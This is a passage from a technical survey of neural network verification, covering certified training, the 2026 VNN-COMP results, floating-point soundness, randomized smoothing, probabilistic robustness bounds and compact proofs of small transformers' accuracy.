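Researchers can also change the network instead of the verifier. Ordinary training lowers the average loss, a measure of how wrong the scores are, on the training pictures. Training for robustness would lower the average of the largest loss in each picture's region, but nobody can compute that largest loss exactly for a network of useful size. *Adversarial training* estimates it with the loss on the worst picture that an attack finds, which can be too low because the attack may miss a worse one. *Certified training* replaces it with an upper limit that can be too high, usually computed by interval propagation. Minimizing this limit moves the weights towards values that give tight intervals, but makes the network somewhat less accurate on unaltered pictures.

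*Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma, 2026) reports that training with tighter relaxations consistently gives worse results than training with plain intervals. Other researchers attribute this to a less continuous objective that is harder to optimize. The best current methods combine interval training with training on attacks. One of them, MTL-IBP, minimizes α times the interval loss plus 1 − α times the loss under attack (this α is unrelated to the slopes in CROWN). The mixed loss is no longer an upper bound on the true loss, but this does no harm, because a separate verifier checks the finished network.

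*Certified accuracy* is the share of test pictures that the network classifies correctly and for which a verifier proves local robustness. The table compares it with accuracy on unaltered pictures ("clean") and under AutoAttack, a standard set of attacks. Melis and colleagues introduce AD-CERT, which trains a network to imitate the scores of an adversarially trained one while keeping its own intervals narrow. SortNet uses a special architecture instead of ReLU units.

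| CIFAR-10 network | ε | Clean | Under attack | Certified | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 2/255 | 88.67% | 72.41% | about 0 | Melis and colleagues |
| AD-CERT | 2/255 | 79.21% | 68.39% | 65.08% | Melis and colleagues |
| MTL-IBP | 2/255 | 83.54% | – | 66.04% | Ladner and colleagues |
| Adversarial training | 8/255 | 73.55% | 41.99% | about 0 | Melis and colleagues |
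| AD-CERT | 8/255 | 53.69% | 36.69% | 35.84% | Melis and colleagues |
| MTL-IBP | 8/255 | 57.19% | – | 35.49% | Ladner and colleagues |
| SortNet | 8/255 | 54.84% | – | 40.39% | Melis and colleagues |

The true share of test pictures on which a network is robust lies between its certified accuracy and its accuracy under attack. For AD-CERT at 2/255, these differ by only about three percentage points. For the adversarially trained network, the true share could be anywhere up to 72.41%. Its certified accuracy of "about 0" rests on little evidence, since Melis and colleagues ran α,β-CROWN on only ten pictures, and it verified none of them within 1,000 seconds each. If those ten were a random sample, the certified accuracy could still be as high as 26% at 95% confidence.

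Larger networks do much better against attacks. *VanillaBench* (2026) lists CIFAR-10 models trained for robustness that keep 27–64% accuracy under attack at 8/255 and reach 82–94% on unaltered pictures. An ordinary network reaches 99.44% on unaltered pictures. Requiring a proof at 8/255 means accepting a classifier that gets more than 40% of unaltered pictures wrong.

Progress at this radius has been slow. Plain interval training, the oldest method in the comparison by Melis and colleagues, certifies 35.28%, about half a point less than AD-CERT. Kaulen and colleagues tuned several methods with the same procedure and also found little difference between them at 8/255, though newer methods were clearly better at 2/255.

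Certified accuracy is an average-case figure. Each proof covers every small change to one picture, but the percentage is an average over pictures drawn from some distribution. By Hoeffding's inequality, the percentage measured on 10,000 test pictures is within two percentage points of the true average at 99.9% confidence, provided the test pictures did not influence the network. That condition usually fails because researchers in this field commonly choose training settings by their results on the test pictures, as Kaulen and colleagues note. They did so themselves for comparability, and when they repeated the tuning on separate pictures, the results were worse in every case.

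Verification takes a long time even for networks trained to make it easy. On the networks that Kaulen and colleagues selected for two training methods at 2/255, it took 1,311 and 1,585 hours with a limit of 1,000 seconds per picture. Lowering the limit to 100 seconds reduced these times to 208 and 227 hours, and the same networks still ranked best.

### The 2026 competition

The annual verification competition, VNN-COMP, shows more broadly what verifiers can do. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, by Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), ranked seven tools. The 2026 competition had 13 tools, and its main track had 3,373 tasks, each with its own time limit. The table shows seven of those 13 tools. Several entered only some of the benchmarks, which lowers their share.

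| Tool | Proofs | Counterexamples | Share of tasks solved | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 1,982 | 1,182 | 94% | 1 |
| Vibecheck | 1,947 | 1,161 | 92% | 0 |
| PyRAT | 1,586 | 1,093 | 79% | 0 |
| NeuralSAT | 1,639 | 998 | 78% | 94 |
| SuperSimple | 544 | 1,007 | 46% | 14 |
| nnenum | 683 | 695 | 41% | 58 |
| Agate | 254 | 0 | 8% | 955 |

SuperSimple is a deliberately basic entry that runs an attack, then CROWN, then α-CROWN, and stops if none of them settles the question. Splitting and other refinements account for most of the difference between its 46% and the winner's 94%. Claude Code, an AI system, wrote the runner-up, Vibecheck, for its developers over two months.

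The "wrong answers" include cases where a tool failed to supply a counterexample in valid form. Agate's developer attributes part of its poor result to a last-minute bug that caused such errors. On a benchmark of sentence classifiers, NeuralSAT solved 963 of 1,080 tasks, worth 9,630 points, but lost 12,900 points because each of its 86 wrong answers carried a 150-point penalty.

A wrong proof is discovered only if someone finds a real counterexample. The tool ACT, which finished tenth overall, reported proofs for all 200 tasks with small vision transformers, while α,β-CROWN reported 123 and no other tool reported more than 111. The benchmark's designers had removed most pictures for which an attack succeeds, and they warn that the benchmark may therefore fail to reveal unsound verifiers. ACT's proofs may all be correct, but the competition was unlikely to expose any that were wrong.

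The overall share of 94% also depends on the mix of tasks, nearly a third of which concern the sentence classifiers, with only about 4,000 parameters (trained weights and biases) each. The winner's results on individual benchmarks vary widely:

| Benchmark | Parameters | Inputs | Solved by α,β-CROWN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence classifiers | 4,000 | 30 | 1,080 of 1,080 |
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 5 | 186 of 186 |
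| Vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 3,072 | 123 of 200 |
| CIFAR-100 classifiers | 2.5–3.8 million | 3,072 | 160 of 200 |
| VGG-16 | 138 million | 150,528 | 18 of 18 |

On ACAS Xu, three tools settled all 186 questions with a limit of about two minutes per question, whereas the original runs took from seconds to days. Ladner and colleagues also included 60 tasks on networks from certified training. For 36 of them, α,β-CROWN had needed more than 100 seconds or failed in advance tests. It went on to solve 38 of the 60.

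A network's size is evidently a poor guide to how hard it is to verify. VGG-16, an image classifier with 138 million parameters, is the largest network in the competition, and α,β-CROWN proved every VGG-16 property in the benchmark. Some of these properties allow only one pixel to change, which keeps most units decided. The vision transformers are about 2,000 times smaller, but their tasks allow every pixel to change, and the designers left out tasks that a basic form of CROWN could solve.

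VGG-16 has slightly more parameters than the smallest version of the 2019 language model GPT-2, which has 124 million. Kimi K2, an openly available language model from 2025, has about a trillion, roughly 7,000 times as many as VGG-16. The leading laboratories do not publish the sizes of their models.

Even GPT-2 is hard to bound, because transformers multiply computed values by one another and a verifier has to bound these products as well as ReLUs. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) tries to certify single attention layers, the parts of a transformer that combine information from different words. In GPT-2's second layer, with changes of at most 0.001, CROWN certified one of 480 test cases (0.2%), and a new method certified 47.9%. These cases come from five text samples and concern the inside of one layer, so they don't establish anything about the text that the model produces.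 The competition's sentence benchmark doesn't verify the language model, which turns each sentence into a list of numbers. The verifier checks only a small classifier that takes 30 of those numbers as input.

### Exact arithmetic and real computers

Nearly all these proofs concern a network that computes with exact real numbers. Computers round. A standard 64-bit number holds 53 significant binary digits, so beyond 2⁵³ it can represent only even integers. In that arithmetic, 2⁵³ + 1 rounds back to 2⁵³, and

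2⁵³ + 1 − 2⁵³ = 0, but 2⁵³ − 2⁵³ + 1 = 1.

A network adds up long lists of numbers, and the order of addition depends on the processor, the software library and how many pictures the computer handles at once. On parallel hardware, the order can change from run to run.

Careful verifiers round their lower limits down and their upper limits up, so that the exact result always lies between them. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, prove that these limits do not always contain the deployed network's result. For example, a verifier that adds the sum above in the second order gets the range [1, 1], since no rounding occurs, and this contains the exact answer. A computer that adds in the first order outputs 0, which is outside that range.

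They then tested eight verifiers, including β-CROWN, on networks they had altered to behave differently depending on the computer. One network classified 98% of handwritten digits correctly in 64-bit arithmetic and almost none in 32-bit arithmetic. Every verifier was unsound for at least some of these networks as deployed, because it certified pictures without accounting for the altered behaviour.

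Szász and colleagues built the networks to cause this failure, so the result doesn't show how often certificates fail for ordinary networks. Rounding errors are usually tiny compared with the margin. The danger is greater when the network comes from someone who might want to deceive the verifier, because a certificate for the exact network would not reveal the deception.

If the deployed network runs its operations in a fixed, known order, interval propagation that uses the same order, precision and rounding rules is sound for that network too. Covering every possible order is much harder, and Szász and colleagues suspect that finding the order with the most extreme result is NP-hard. *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (2026) addresses rounding on small classifiers. Its CIFAR-10 network has eight hidden layers of at most 512 units.

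Rounding also led the organizers of the 2026 competition to change how they check counterexamples. Earlier editions accepted counterexamples that violated the stated limits by a small tolerance, so a proof and a counterexample for the same task could both count as correct if the property was true as written but false once relaxed. Now the input must satisfy the stated limits exactly, and the organizers run the network on it with one fixed version of a standard program. If the output breaks the property outright, the counterexample is correct, and any tool that reported a proof loses 150 points. If the output breaks the property only when the organizers allow an error of 0.0001, the tool that submitted the counterexample still gets its 10 points, but the counterexample can't be used against another tool's proof. Ladner and colleagues say a longer-term goal is to require tools to supply their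 proofs in a checkable form too.

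## The same classifier under random noise

A robustness certificate covers every change of up to ε, including changes that only an attacker would make. Sensor noise, compression and rounding also alter pixel values, but nobody chooses those changes to fool the network. For these, it is more natural to ask the average-case question of how often noise from a known distribution changes the class the network assigns to a picture.

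*Probabilistically Robust Learning* (Robey, Chamon and colleagues, 2022) turns this into a requirement. A classifier is *probabilistically robust* at a picture if it gives the correct class for all but at most a fraction ρ of the allowed perturbations. With ρ = 0.01 and uniform noise, it must be right on at least 99% of the altered copies. *A Statistical Approach to Assessing Neural Network Robustness* (Webb, Rainforth and colleagues, 2018) estimates the failure probability itself, without setting a tolerance.

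Webb and colleagues defend the average-case question much as Mangal and colleagues do. A network that recognizes objects in a car's path, for example, will almost certainly never be perfectly robust, but the manufacturer still has to decide whether it is safe enough to use. Random noise can also be a real threat. *PROVEN* (Weng, Chen and colleagues, 2018) mentions an experiment in which Gaussian noise alone fooled Google's image-recognition service.

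Adversarial training makes a network less accurate on unaltered pictures. Robey and colleagues attribute this to failures in a tiny part of the region around each picture. Their own training method draws random perturbations of each picture and minimizes the mean loss over the fraction ρ with the highest loss. The table shows their results on CIFAR-10, with changes of up to 8/255 per colour value.

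| Training | Correct on unaltered pictures | Correct on at least 99% of noise | Correct under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94.38% | 79.17% | 1.25% |
| Adversarial | 84.38% | 82.32% | 47.07% |
| Probabilistically robust | 93.82% | 88.55% | 0.71% |

The new method has the best result under noise and loses almost no accuracy on unaltered pictures. But an attacker succeeds against the resulting network on more than 99% of the pictures.

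### A thin slice of a ball

The same network can have both 88.55% and 0.71% because a picture has so many dimensions. Suppose that, in a ball of radius r around a picture with 3,072 colour values, the network errs at every point more than r/10 from the centre in one particular direction. An attacker who knows the direction needs to go only a tenth of the way to the edge. A random point's distance from the centre is spread over all 3,072 directions, so its position along any one of them has a standard deviation of only about r/55. The region where the network errs begins about 5.5 standard deviations out, and a random point in the ball has about a one in 70 million chance of landing there.

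If every picture has a slice like this, each in its own direction, an attack can succeed on every picture. But a tester who tries three million random perturbations of one picture has only a 4% chance of seeing a failure.

Robey and colleagues analyse the same geometry for two classes of Gaussian data. A linear classifier meets their requirement at a point if the boundary between the classes is at least a distance v away, where v is the distance from the centre of the ball to a slice that contains a share ρ of it. They prove that the loss of accuracy shrinks towards zero as the number of dimensions grows if ρ is above zero, but not if ρ = 0. They present this as an advantage of their approach, but it also shows how weak the requirement is. With 3,072 dimensions and ρ = 0.01, v is about 4% of the ball's radius, so the classifier is safe only from deliberate changes up to that size.

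Webb and colleagues concede that when there is an effective adversary, the distance to the nearest counterexample may matter more than how common counterexamples are.

### Multilevel splitting

Even when the noise really is random, plain sampling needs a great many runs to measure a rate of one in 70 million. Webb and colleagues use *multilevel splitting*, a method from 1951 that writes a tiny probability as a product of larger ones. Let s(x) be the highest score of any wrong class minus the score of the correct class, so that the network fails when s(x) is at least 0. For a series of levels L₁ < L₂ < … < L_K = 0,

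Pr[s ≥ 0] = Pr[s ≥ L₁] × Pr[s ≥ L₂ given s ≥ L₁] × … × Pr[s ≥ 0 given s ≥ L_(K−1)].

The algorithm chooses the levels as it goes:

1. Draw 10,000 noisy copies of the picture and compute s for each.
2. Keep the tenth with the highest values. The lowest of these values becomes the next level, and the corresponding factor is 0.1.
3. Duplicate the survivors until there are 10,000 again. Move each one by a random walk that follows the noise distribution and rejects any step below the current level.
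4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the level reaches 0. The last factor is the share of copies on which the network fails.

For the slice above, splitting would give seven factors of 0.1 and a last factor of about 0.14, for a product of about 1.4 × 10⁻⁸. With 1,000 steps per walk, it takes about 70 million runs of the network. Plain sampling with that many runs would find one failure on average, which is too few for a useful estimate. The splitting estimate would have a standard error of about 8% if the random walks made the copies fully independent.

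Webb and colleagues tested the method on a small network with six inputs that predicts whether two cars will collide. Formal verifiers had already shown that 172 of 500 properties of this network had a counterexample and the other 328 did not. Splitting found a counterexample for all 172 and returned zero for the rest. Plain sampling with 10 billion runs per property missed eight of the rarest failures and took about three minutes per property, while splitting typically took three seconds. On an image classifier with about two million parameters, splitting agreed with plain sampling for failures common enough for plain sampling to find.

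A nonzero result comes with a counterexample, which proves that the network can fail. A zero means only that the running estimate fell below a preset floor, which was about 10⁻¹⁰⁹ in one experiment. The probability itself is a heuristic estimate, and Cohen and colleagues decided against the method because it seemed to lack formal guarantees. The method also works only if the random walks can reach the failures through inputs with steadily rising s. In the networks built from 3-SAT formulas, an input that satisfies all but one clause can be far from the only solution, so the walks may never find that solution.

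### Randomized smoothing

A low failure rate under noise is weak evidence about the worst case for the original classifier f. But it can support a worst-case guarantee for a smoothed classifier g, which takes a majority vote of f's outputs on copies of the picture, each with independent Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ added to every colour value.

Suppose f returns class A on a share p of the noisy copies of a picture x, with p above one half. Cohen and colleagues prove that g then returns A for every picture within a distance

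R = σ Φ⁻¹(p)

of x. Here Φ⁻¹(p) is the point on a standard normal curve with a share p of the probability below it, and distance means the square root of the sum of the squared changes.

To prove this, they look for the worst possible f. An attacker who changes the picture by δ also moves the centre of the noise by δ. About f we know only that it returns A on some set of points that the noise around x hits with probability p. The attacker's move makes points far along δ more likely and points on the opposite side less likely, and how much a point's likelihood changes depends only on its position along δ. The set that loses the most probability is therefore a half-space, which contains every point up to σΦ⁻¹(p) from x in the direction of δ and none beyond. Measured from the new centre, the edge of this half-space is only σΦ⁻¹(p) − |δ| away, so the noise now hits it with probability

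Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − |δ|/σ),

where |δ| is the length of δ. This is more than one half as long as |δ| is less than σΦ⁻¹(p). Any other f with the same p does at least as well, so A still wins the vote.

With σ = 0.5 and p = 0.99, Φ⁻¹(p) is 2.33 and the radius is 1.16. In practice, the tester estimates p from samples. If f returns A on all of 100,000 noisy copies, the tester can say with 99.9% confidence that f fails on at most 6.9 in 100,000. This gives Φ⁻¹(p) = 3.81 and a radius of 1.91, which is the largest that 100,000 samples can certify at this noise level, even if f never fails. To certify a radius of 2.5, f would have to return A on all of about 24 million copies. More noise would also increase the radius, but it would hide more of the image.

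A radius of 1 lets an attacker change one value by the full 255 steps, or 1,000 values by 8 steps each. Covering every change of up to 8/255 per value, as the verifiers in the last section try to do, requires a radius of 1.74 for a CIFAR-10 picture and 12.2 for a photograph of 224 by 224 pixels.

This guarantee covers deliberate changes as well as random ones, but it applies only to g, so anyone who certifies g and then deploys the original classifier f has no guarantee. The original classifier may still err at points very close to x, because the correct votes that determine g's answer can outnumber those errors.

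When g is deployed, every answer requires a new vote, which takes time. On ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, Cohen and colleagues needed 0.15 seconds for a vote over 100 noisy copies. With σ = 0.25, the vote was too close to call for 12% of the pictures, so the classifier abstained. With 10,000 copies, it abstained on 1%. An attacker can also force abstentions by choosing a change just inside the certified radius that makes the vote nearly even.

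The main advantage of smoothing is that the theorem assumes nothing about f, so it works for networks of any size. In 2019 it was the only method that had certified classifiers on full-size ImageNet pictures. Cohen and colleagues reported these results, from 500 pictures that took 110 seconds each to certify:

| Radius | Certified accuracy | Accuracy of the same classifier on unaltered pictures |
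|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 49% | 67% |
| 1.0 | 37% | 57% |
| 2.0 | 19% | 57% |
| 3.0 | 12% | 44% |

Ordinary classifiers do badly on noisy pictures, so Cohen and colleagues trained f on noisy copies. Newer systems clean up each noisy copy with a second network before they classify it. The theorem still applies if f is taken to be the two networks together. According to *Dual Randomized Smoothing* (2025), diffusion models, the kind of network behind many image generators, have been highly effective for this and gave state-of-the-art results with off-the-shelf components. *Adaptive Diffusion Denoised Smoothing* (2025) combines such a model with a classifier that gets 88.6% of unaltered photographs right, and tests the combination on ImageNet at much higher noise levels, with σ between 1 and 2.

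Denoised images still differ from real ones. To address this, *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* (2025) proposes training the classifier on the cases where the denoiser's errors in estimating the noise do the most harm. On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, this raised certified accuracy at a radius of 1.25 from 89.8% to 92.0%.

### Proving how often noise changes the class

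Weng and colleagues prove limits on the original classifier's failure probability under noise. They start from the linear lower limit on the margin, a·x + d, that CROWN and similar methods compute. The probability that this function is positive is a proved lower bound on the probability that the predicted class stays the same. This bound is much easier to calculate than the true probability, because a·x + d is only a weighted sum of random numbers, and it takes almost no computation beyond that needed for the worst-case bound.

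If all 3,072 weights in a have the same size c, the worst perturbation lowers the sum by 3,072cε. Independent uniform noise lowers it by more than about 119cε only once in 10,000 draws. At a survival probability of 99.99%, the certified ε could therefore in principle be about 26 times as large. Weng and colleagues report gains in ε of at most 78.9% on small networks and 32.8% on large ones. One reason the gains are smaller is that the linear function has to be valid on the whole region, and a larger ε leaves more units undecided, which loosens the bound.

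*BaB-prob* tightens these bounds by splitting on undecided ReLU units, as Reluplex does. It bounds the probability of each branch, adds up the results, and splits the branch with the widest gap between its bounds. *BaB-prob* proves that this procedure is sound and complete for ReLU networks if it computes the branch probabilities exactly.

They compared BaB-prob with PROVEN and with the tool by Boetius and colleagues, which splits the inputs instead. Each task was to decide within two minutes whether the output stays correct with at least 95% probability under Gaussian noise. The table shows the share of tasks each tool solved, using the better of two versions of BaB-prob.

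| Networks | Inputs | PROVEN | Splitting the inputs | BaB-prob |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 5 | 10% | 92% | 48% |
| Sentence classifiers | 30 | 35% | 42% | 99.8% |
| MNIST, six hidden layers of 1,024 units | 784 | 20% | 10% | 93% |
| CIFAR-10, four convolutional layers | 3,072 | 3% | 0% | 33% |

Splitting the inputs is clearly better with five inputs, and splitting the units is better with many. But BaB-prob estimated the branch probabilities by sampling in these experiments, so its verdicts are confidence bounds, nearly all at more than 99.99%. Plain sampling can reach the same confidence with very little computation. If 180 random copies in a row keep the correct class, the probability of keeping it is at least 95%, at 99.99% confidence. BaB-prob would have an advantage over sampling if it computed the branch probabilities exactly, because its verdicts would then be proofs.

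### Sampled ranges inside a worst-case verifier

*Probabilistically Tightened Linear Relaxation-based Perturbation Analysis for Neural Network Verification* returns to the worst-case question and uses samples for only one part of the answer. Its method, PT-LiRPA, estimates the range of inputs to each ReLU unit instead of proving it. It runs the network on random points from the region, usually 350,000, and records the smallest and largest input each unit receives. It then uses this range to draw the usual lines around each ReLU. The sampled range never extends beyond the true one, so any error makes it too narrow, which is the unsafe direction.

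One of the method's two guarantees covers only part of the region and follows from the same calculation as the 3/N rule. For a single unit, 4,603 random points are enough to say with 99% confidence that at most one point in a thousand would give a larger value than any seen. With more samples, this extends to all units together, and the final bound then holds on at least a chosen share of the region, such as 99.9%. An attacker can look for a counterexample in the rest, which is far larger than the one-in-70-million slice above.

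The other guarantee covers every point in the region, at a stated confidence. PT-LiRPA obtains it by widening each sampled range by an amount that depends on the gap between the two most extreme samples and on an estimate of how quickly the tail thins out. This method relies on extreme-value theory, as the timing estimates for real-time programs do, and like them it can't account for a small set of extreme inputs that no sample hit. The reliability of the stated 99% therefore depends on the assumption about the tail.

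An example from the PT-LiRPA paper shows that the correction can be too small. The output of a small network with two inputs has a true range of −33.0 to 18.89. Applying the correction directly to 10,000 sampled outputs gave an upper limit of 18.83, which is slightly too low. PT-LiRPA uses corrected ranges only for the hidden units and then applies the relaxation, whose slack can make up for such errors. Its result was −34.9 to 24.3, which contains the true range. CROWN, which uses proved ranges throughout, gave −42 to 24.3.

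On larger networks, the developers measured the average ε that each method certified over ten pictures per network. For a CIFAR-10 network with five layers of 2,048 units, CROWN certified 0.0024, or about 0.6 of a colour step, and PT-LiRPA certified 0.0087, or 2.2 steps. Across seven networks, PT-LiRPA's ε was 1.6 to 3.6 times as large as CROWN's. Its advantage over newer verifiers, whose proved ranges are already tighter, was smaller.

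The paper also reports an ε up to 3.3 times that of PROVEN and 2.3 times that of randomized smoothing, but these ratios compare different guarantees. PROVEN's ε allows a small share of the noise to change the class, and the ε for smoothing applies to a different classifier.

The developers also added PT-LiRPA to α,β-CROWN and tested the combination on tasks from earlier verification competitions. On 24 tasks with a medium-sized image classifier, α,β-CROWN alone proved 15 properties, found 3 counterexamples and left 6 tasks undecided. With sampled ranges, it declared those 6 safe as well, and the total time fell from 1,430 to 426 seconds. Those 6 verdicts depend on the assumption about the tails and on an attack that found no counterexample, so they are not proofs.

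## A small transformer: proving its average accuracy

Cutting the input space into boxes can prove limits on a network's failure rate, but it works well only when the network has a handful of inputs. Another approach is to base the proof on how the network computes its answers, which researchers in *mechanistic interpretability* work out by reverse-engineering trained networks. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) used this approach to prove lower limits on the average accuracy of small transformers, the type of network behind today's language models. Each network reads a list of four whole numbers from 0 to 63 and must output the largest. The average is over all 64⁴ possible lists, about 17 million, each equally likely.

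They trained 151 of these networks from different random starting points. Each has only about 8,300 parameters, so a computer can run it on every list and measure its exact accuracy. The average is 99.92%. Knowing the exact accuracy makes it easy to see how far below it each proof's guarantee falls.

### How the network finds the largest number

The network computes a score for each of the 64 possible answers and picks the answer with the highest score. Most of each score comes from a single *attention head*. The head computes an attention score for each number in the list and turns these into weights that add up to 1, each proportional to e raised to the attention score. Each number has a fixed contribution to the 64 answer scores, and the head takes the weighted average of these contributions. A *direct path* adds a small contribution from the last number in the list.

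Gross and colleagues found that the attention score rises by about 1.24 from each number to the next and hardly depends on anything else. Each number therefore gets about e^1.24, or 3.4, times the weight of the number just below it. In the list 12, 40, 38, 5, the 40 gets about 92% of the weight and the 38 gets nearly all the rest. Each number mainly raises the score of the answer equal to itself, so the head in effect copies the largest number to the output. (The smallest numbers, up to about 6, don't do this reliably, but they are the maximum in only about one list in 8,000.)

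### From brute force to shorter proofs

A *compact proof* of accuracy has two parts. The first is a theorem which states that, for any network of this design, a certain calculation on the weights never gives more than the true accuracy. The second is the record of a computer doing that calculation for one particular network. The second part is much longer, so Gross and colleagues measure a proof's length by the number of arithmetic operations. A mistaken account of how the network works can weaken the bound but can't make it false, because the theorem holds for every network. (They leave the effect of rounding errors to later work.)

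The brute-force proof runs the network on every list. It gives the exact accuracy, but takes about 2⁴⁷ operations, or 140 trillion.

The next proof uses the fact that the head computes a weighted average. To show that the network is right on 12, 40, 38, 5, it is enough to check simpler lists with the same maximum, the same last number, and at most one other value. Some of these lists mix 40s with 12s before the final 5, and others mix 40s with 38s. The proof therefore considers only combinations of three numbers, and it assumes the worst order for each. It is called "cubic" because its length grows with the cube of the number of possible values. It takes about four million times fewer operations than brute force and proves an accuracy of 95.3%.

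A still shorter proof can't treat the third number separately in each case. It groups all the numbers far enough below the maximum and assumes that each draws as much attention and does as much harm as the worst of them. The account of the attention head explains why this often works. The maximum typically favours the correct answer by at least 7 points, while a smaller number can favour a wrong answer by about 43 before weighting. If that number is one below the maximum, its lower weight reduces the 43 to about 13, still enough to matter. If it is four below, only 0.3 remains, so it makes little difference which number it is. The proof counts a list as wrong if another number is too close to the maximum, which excludes about 7% of lists for the network that Gross and colleagues examined most closely.

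The table gives averages over the 151 networks for some of the 102 proof strategies they tried.

| Proof | Operations | Proved accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Brute force | 2⁴⁷ | 99.92% (exact) |
| Cubic | 2²⁵ | 95.3% |
| Sub-cubic | 2²¹ | 70.2% |
| Sub-cubic, without the averaging step described below | 2²¹ | 34.9% |
| Sub-cubic, with a simplified calculation of attention scores | 2²² | 67.5% |
| The same, with a simplified direct path as well | 2²¹ | 61.0% |
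| Sub-cubic, with the shortest calculation for both | 2²¹ | 28.3% |

The last three proofs use no fewer operations than the basic sub-cubic one, because the networks are so small and nobody found a shortcut for the copying step. They show how much accuracy a proof loses when the calculation for the other parts has to grow more slowly with network size.

### Why shorter proofs prove less

A short proof over-approximates by replacing many real cases with one imaginary case that combines their worst features. Merging more cases means counting more correct answers as possible errors.

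Understanding the network helps in choosing which cases to merge. Suppose a proof needs the smallest value of f(x, y) + g(y, z), but can vary only two of the three variables at a time. The simple method adds the smallest value of f to the smallest value of g. If f is y and g is −y, with y between 0 and 10, the true sum is always 0, but this method gives 0 − 10 = −10. Like interval arithmetic in the two-neuron example, it lets y take two values at once. If f barely depends on x, a better method is to average f over x, add that average to g, and bound the small remainder separately. In the example, this gives exactly 0. On the transformers, the averaging step raised the proved accuracy from 34.9% to 70.2% without noticeably changing the proof's length.

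Gross and colleagues also compared networks using proofs of about the same length, and they could prove higher accuracy for networks whose attention scores followed the simple rising pattern more closely. Across all the strategies, however, proofs that use more understanding of the network give weaker bounds, because the researchers used that understanding to shorten the proofs, and a shorter description of a network usually leaves something out.

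The advantage over brute force grows quickly with the length of the list. For lists of 20 numbers, brute force would take about 2¹⁴⁸ operations, or 2⁷⁰ times the computation used to train the language model GPT-3. The cubic proof takes under two minutes and proves an accuracy of at least 88.4%. The true accuracy, estimated by sampling, is about 99.5%.

As with the collision-avoidance networks, sampling is better for finding only the rate, since 38,000 random lists give it to within one percentage point at 99.9% confidence. The proved bounds look even weaker as limits on the failure rate. On lists of four numbers, the networks fail 0.08% of the time, while the cubic proof shows only that they fail at most 4.7% of the time. But a compact proof also identifies groups of lists on which the network is certainly right, so it can give a bound for any other distribution over the same lists, which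 a sample from the uniform distribution can't do.

### Small errors that mostly cancel

The main obstacle for Gross and colleagues was the attention scores. These scores form a 64-by-64 table, with a row for each possible last number and a column for each number in the list. The table is the product of four smaller matrices and isn't stored in the network. Nearly all of it follows one pattern, in which scores rise steadily from smaller to larger numbers. A short proof can compute this pattern and a few lesser ones exactly, and bound the remainder without multiplying out the matrices.

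The remainder looks like noise. Each of its entries is a sum of many small positive and negative products, which mostly cancel. A simpler sum shows why this is a problem for a proof. Take 100 terms, each either +0.01 or −0.01. If nothing is known about the signs, the only limit a proof can give is

100 × 0.01 = 1,

because all the signs might agree. If the signs are independent and equally likely to be plus or minus, each term has variance 0.0001, so the sum has variance 0.01 and a typical size (standard deviation) of

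√0.01 = 0.1.

With N terms instead of 100, the proved limit is √N times the typical size. A proof could add up the terms to get the exact sum, but for the network that would require the long calculation the proof is supposed to avoid.

The excess grows when a proof bounds several matrices one after another. The table shows the effect on the remainder in the closely examined network. The important quantity is the largest difference between two entries in the same row, since this is how far the remainder can shift attention from one number to another. On this scale, the main pattern rises by about 7 from one number to the next.

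| Calculation | Limit on the difference |
|---|---|
| Multiply out all four matrices | 1.85 (exact) |
| Multiply out some, then assume the worst for the last step | 5.67 |
| Bound how far each matrix can stretch a vector, then multiply the bounds | 43 |
| Assume the worst at every step, entry by entry | 97 |
| Use the overall size of each matrix (the Frobenius norm) | 2,732 |

The true remainder is too small to reverse the order of two neighbouring numbers, but a remainder of 97 could make the network output a number 13 below the maximum. Switching from partly multiplying out the matrices to the entry-by-entry method lowered the accuracy proved for this network from 64% to 29%.

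Assuming that the signs are independent would remove the obstacle. The sum of 100 terms would then have a probability of about 6 in 10 million of reaching 0.5 in either direction. If the signs had been chosen by coin tosses, that would be a proved probability bound. But a network's weights come from training, which may leave patterns that nobody has noticed. If each pair of signs had a correlation of just 0.1, the typical size of the sum would be 0.33 instead of 0.1.

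Gross and colleagues tested the assumption by replacing the entries of the four leftover matrices with random values from the same distribution. The largest difference then averaged 1.31, with a standard deviation of 0.13. This is much closer to the true value of 1.85 than any of the bounds from the short calculations, but it is about four standard deviations too low. The remainder therefore has some structure, and its errors are larger for larger numbers. The researchers suspect that errors matter less there, because a large maximum tends to be further ahead of the next number. The 1.31 is a heuristic estimate, and one can't tell from the calculation alone that it is too low.

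The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit that funded the work, doubts that proofs can ever cover large networks. ARC's *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* points out that a proof has to bound the worst case of every incidental interaction between a network's parts, and that a lack of structure is hard to prove. For example, nobody has proved that a tenth of the decimal digits of π are zeros. ARC prefers to make an estimate that presumes independence, and to revise it when someone points out a pattern. One such estimate for the same transformer roughly follows the cubic proof, but approximates the errors instead of bounding them. It came much closer to the true accuracy than the proved bounds did.

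### Later proofs and larger networks

*Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (Wu, Jaburi and colleagues, 2024) applies compact proofs to networks that combine two rearrangements of five objects into one. There are 120 rearrangements and so 14,400 possible inputs. The paper uses its account of how such a network works to construct an idealized version. In this version, the correct answer outscores the runner-up by the same margin on every input, so a single run is enough to find the margin. The paper then bounds how far the real network's scores can differ from the idealized ones. The real network must be right on every input where the margin is larger than this bound.

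The proof took 0.75 seconds on average, compared with 2.2 for brute force. It established an accuracy of at least 95% for 45 of 100 networks, but it established nothing for about half. Wu and colleagues inspected these failures and found that many of the networks did not work as the team had assumed. An earlier published account of the same kind of network gave a bound of zero in every case. Wu and colleagues warn that a poor bound is only weak evidence against an account, since the proof may have been looser than necessary. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) recommends the method for judging both the accuracy and the simplicity of an explanation.

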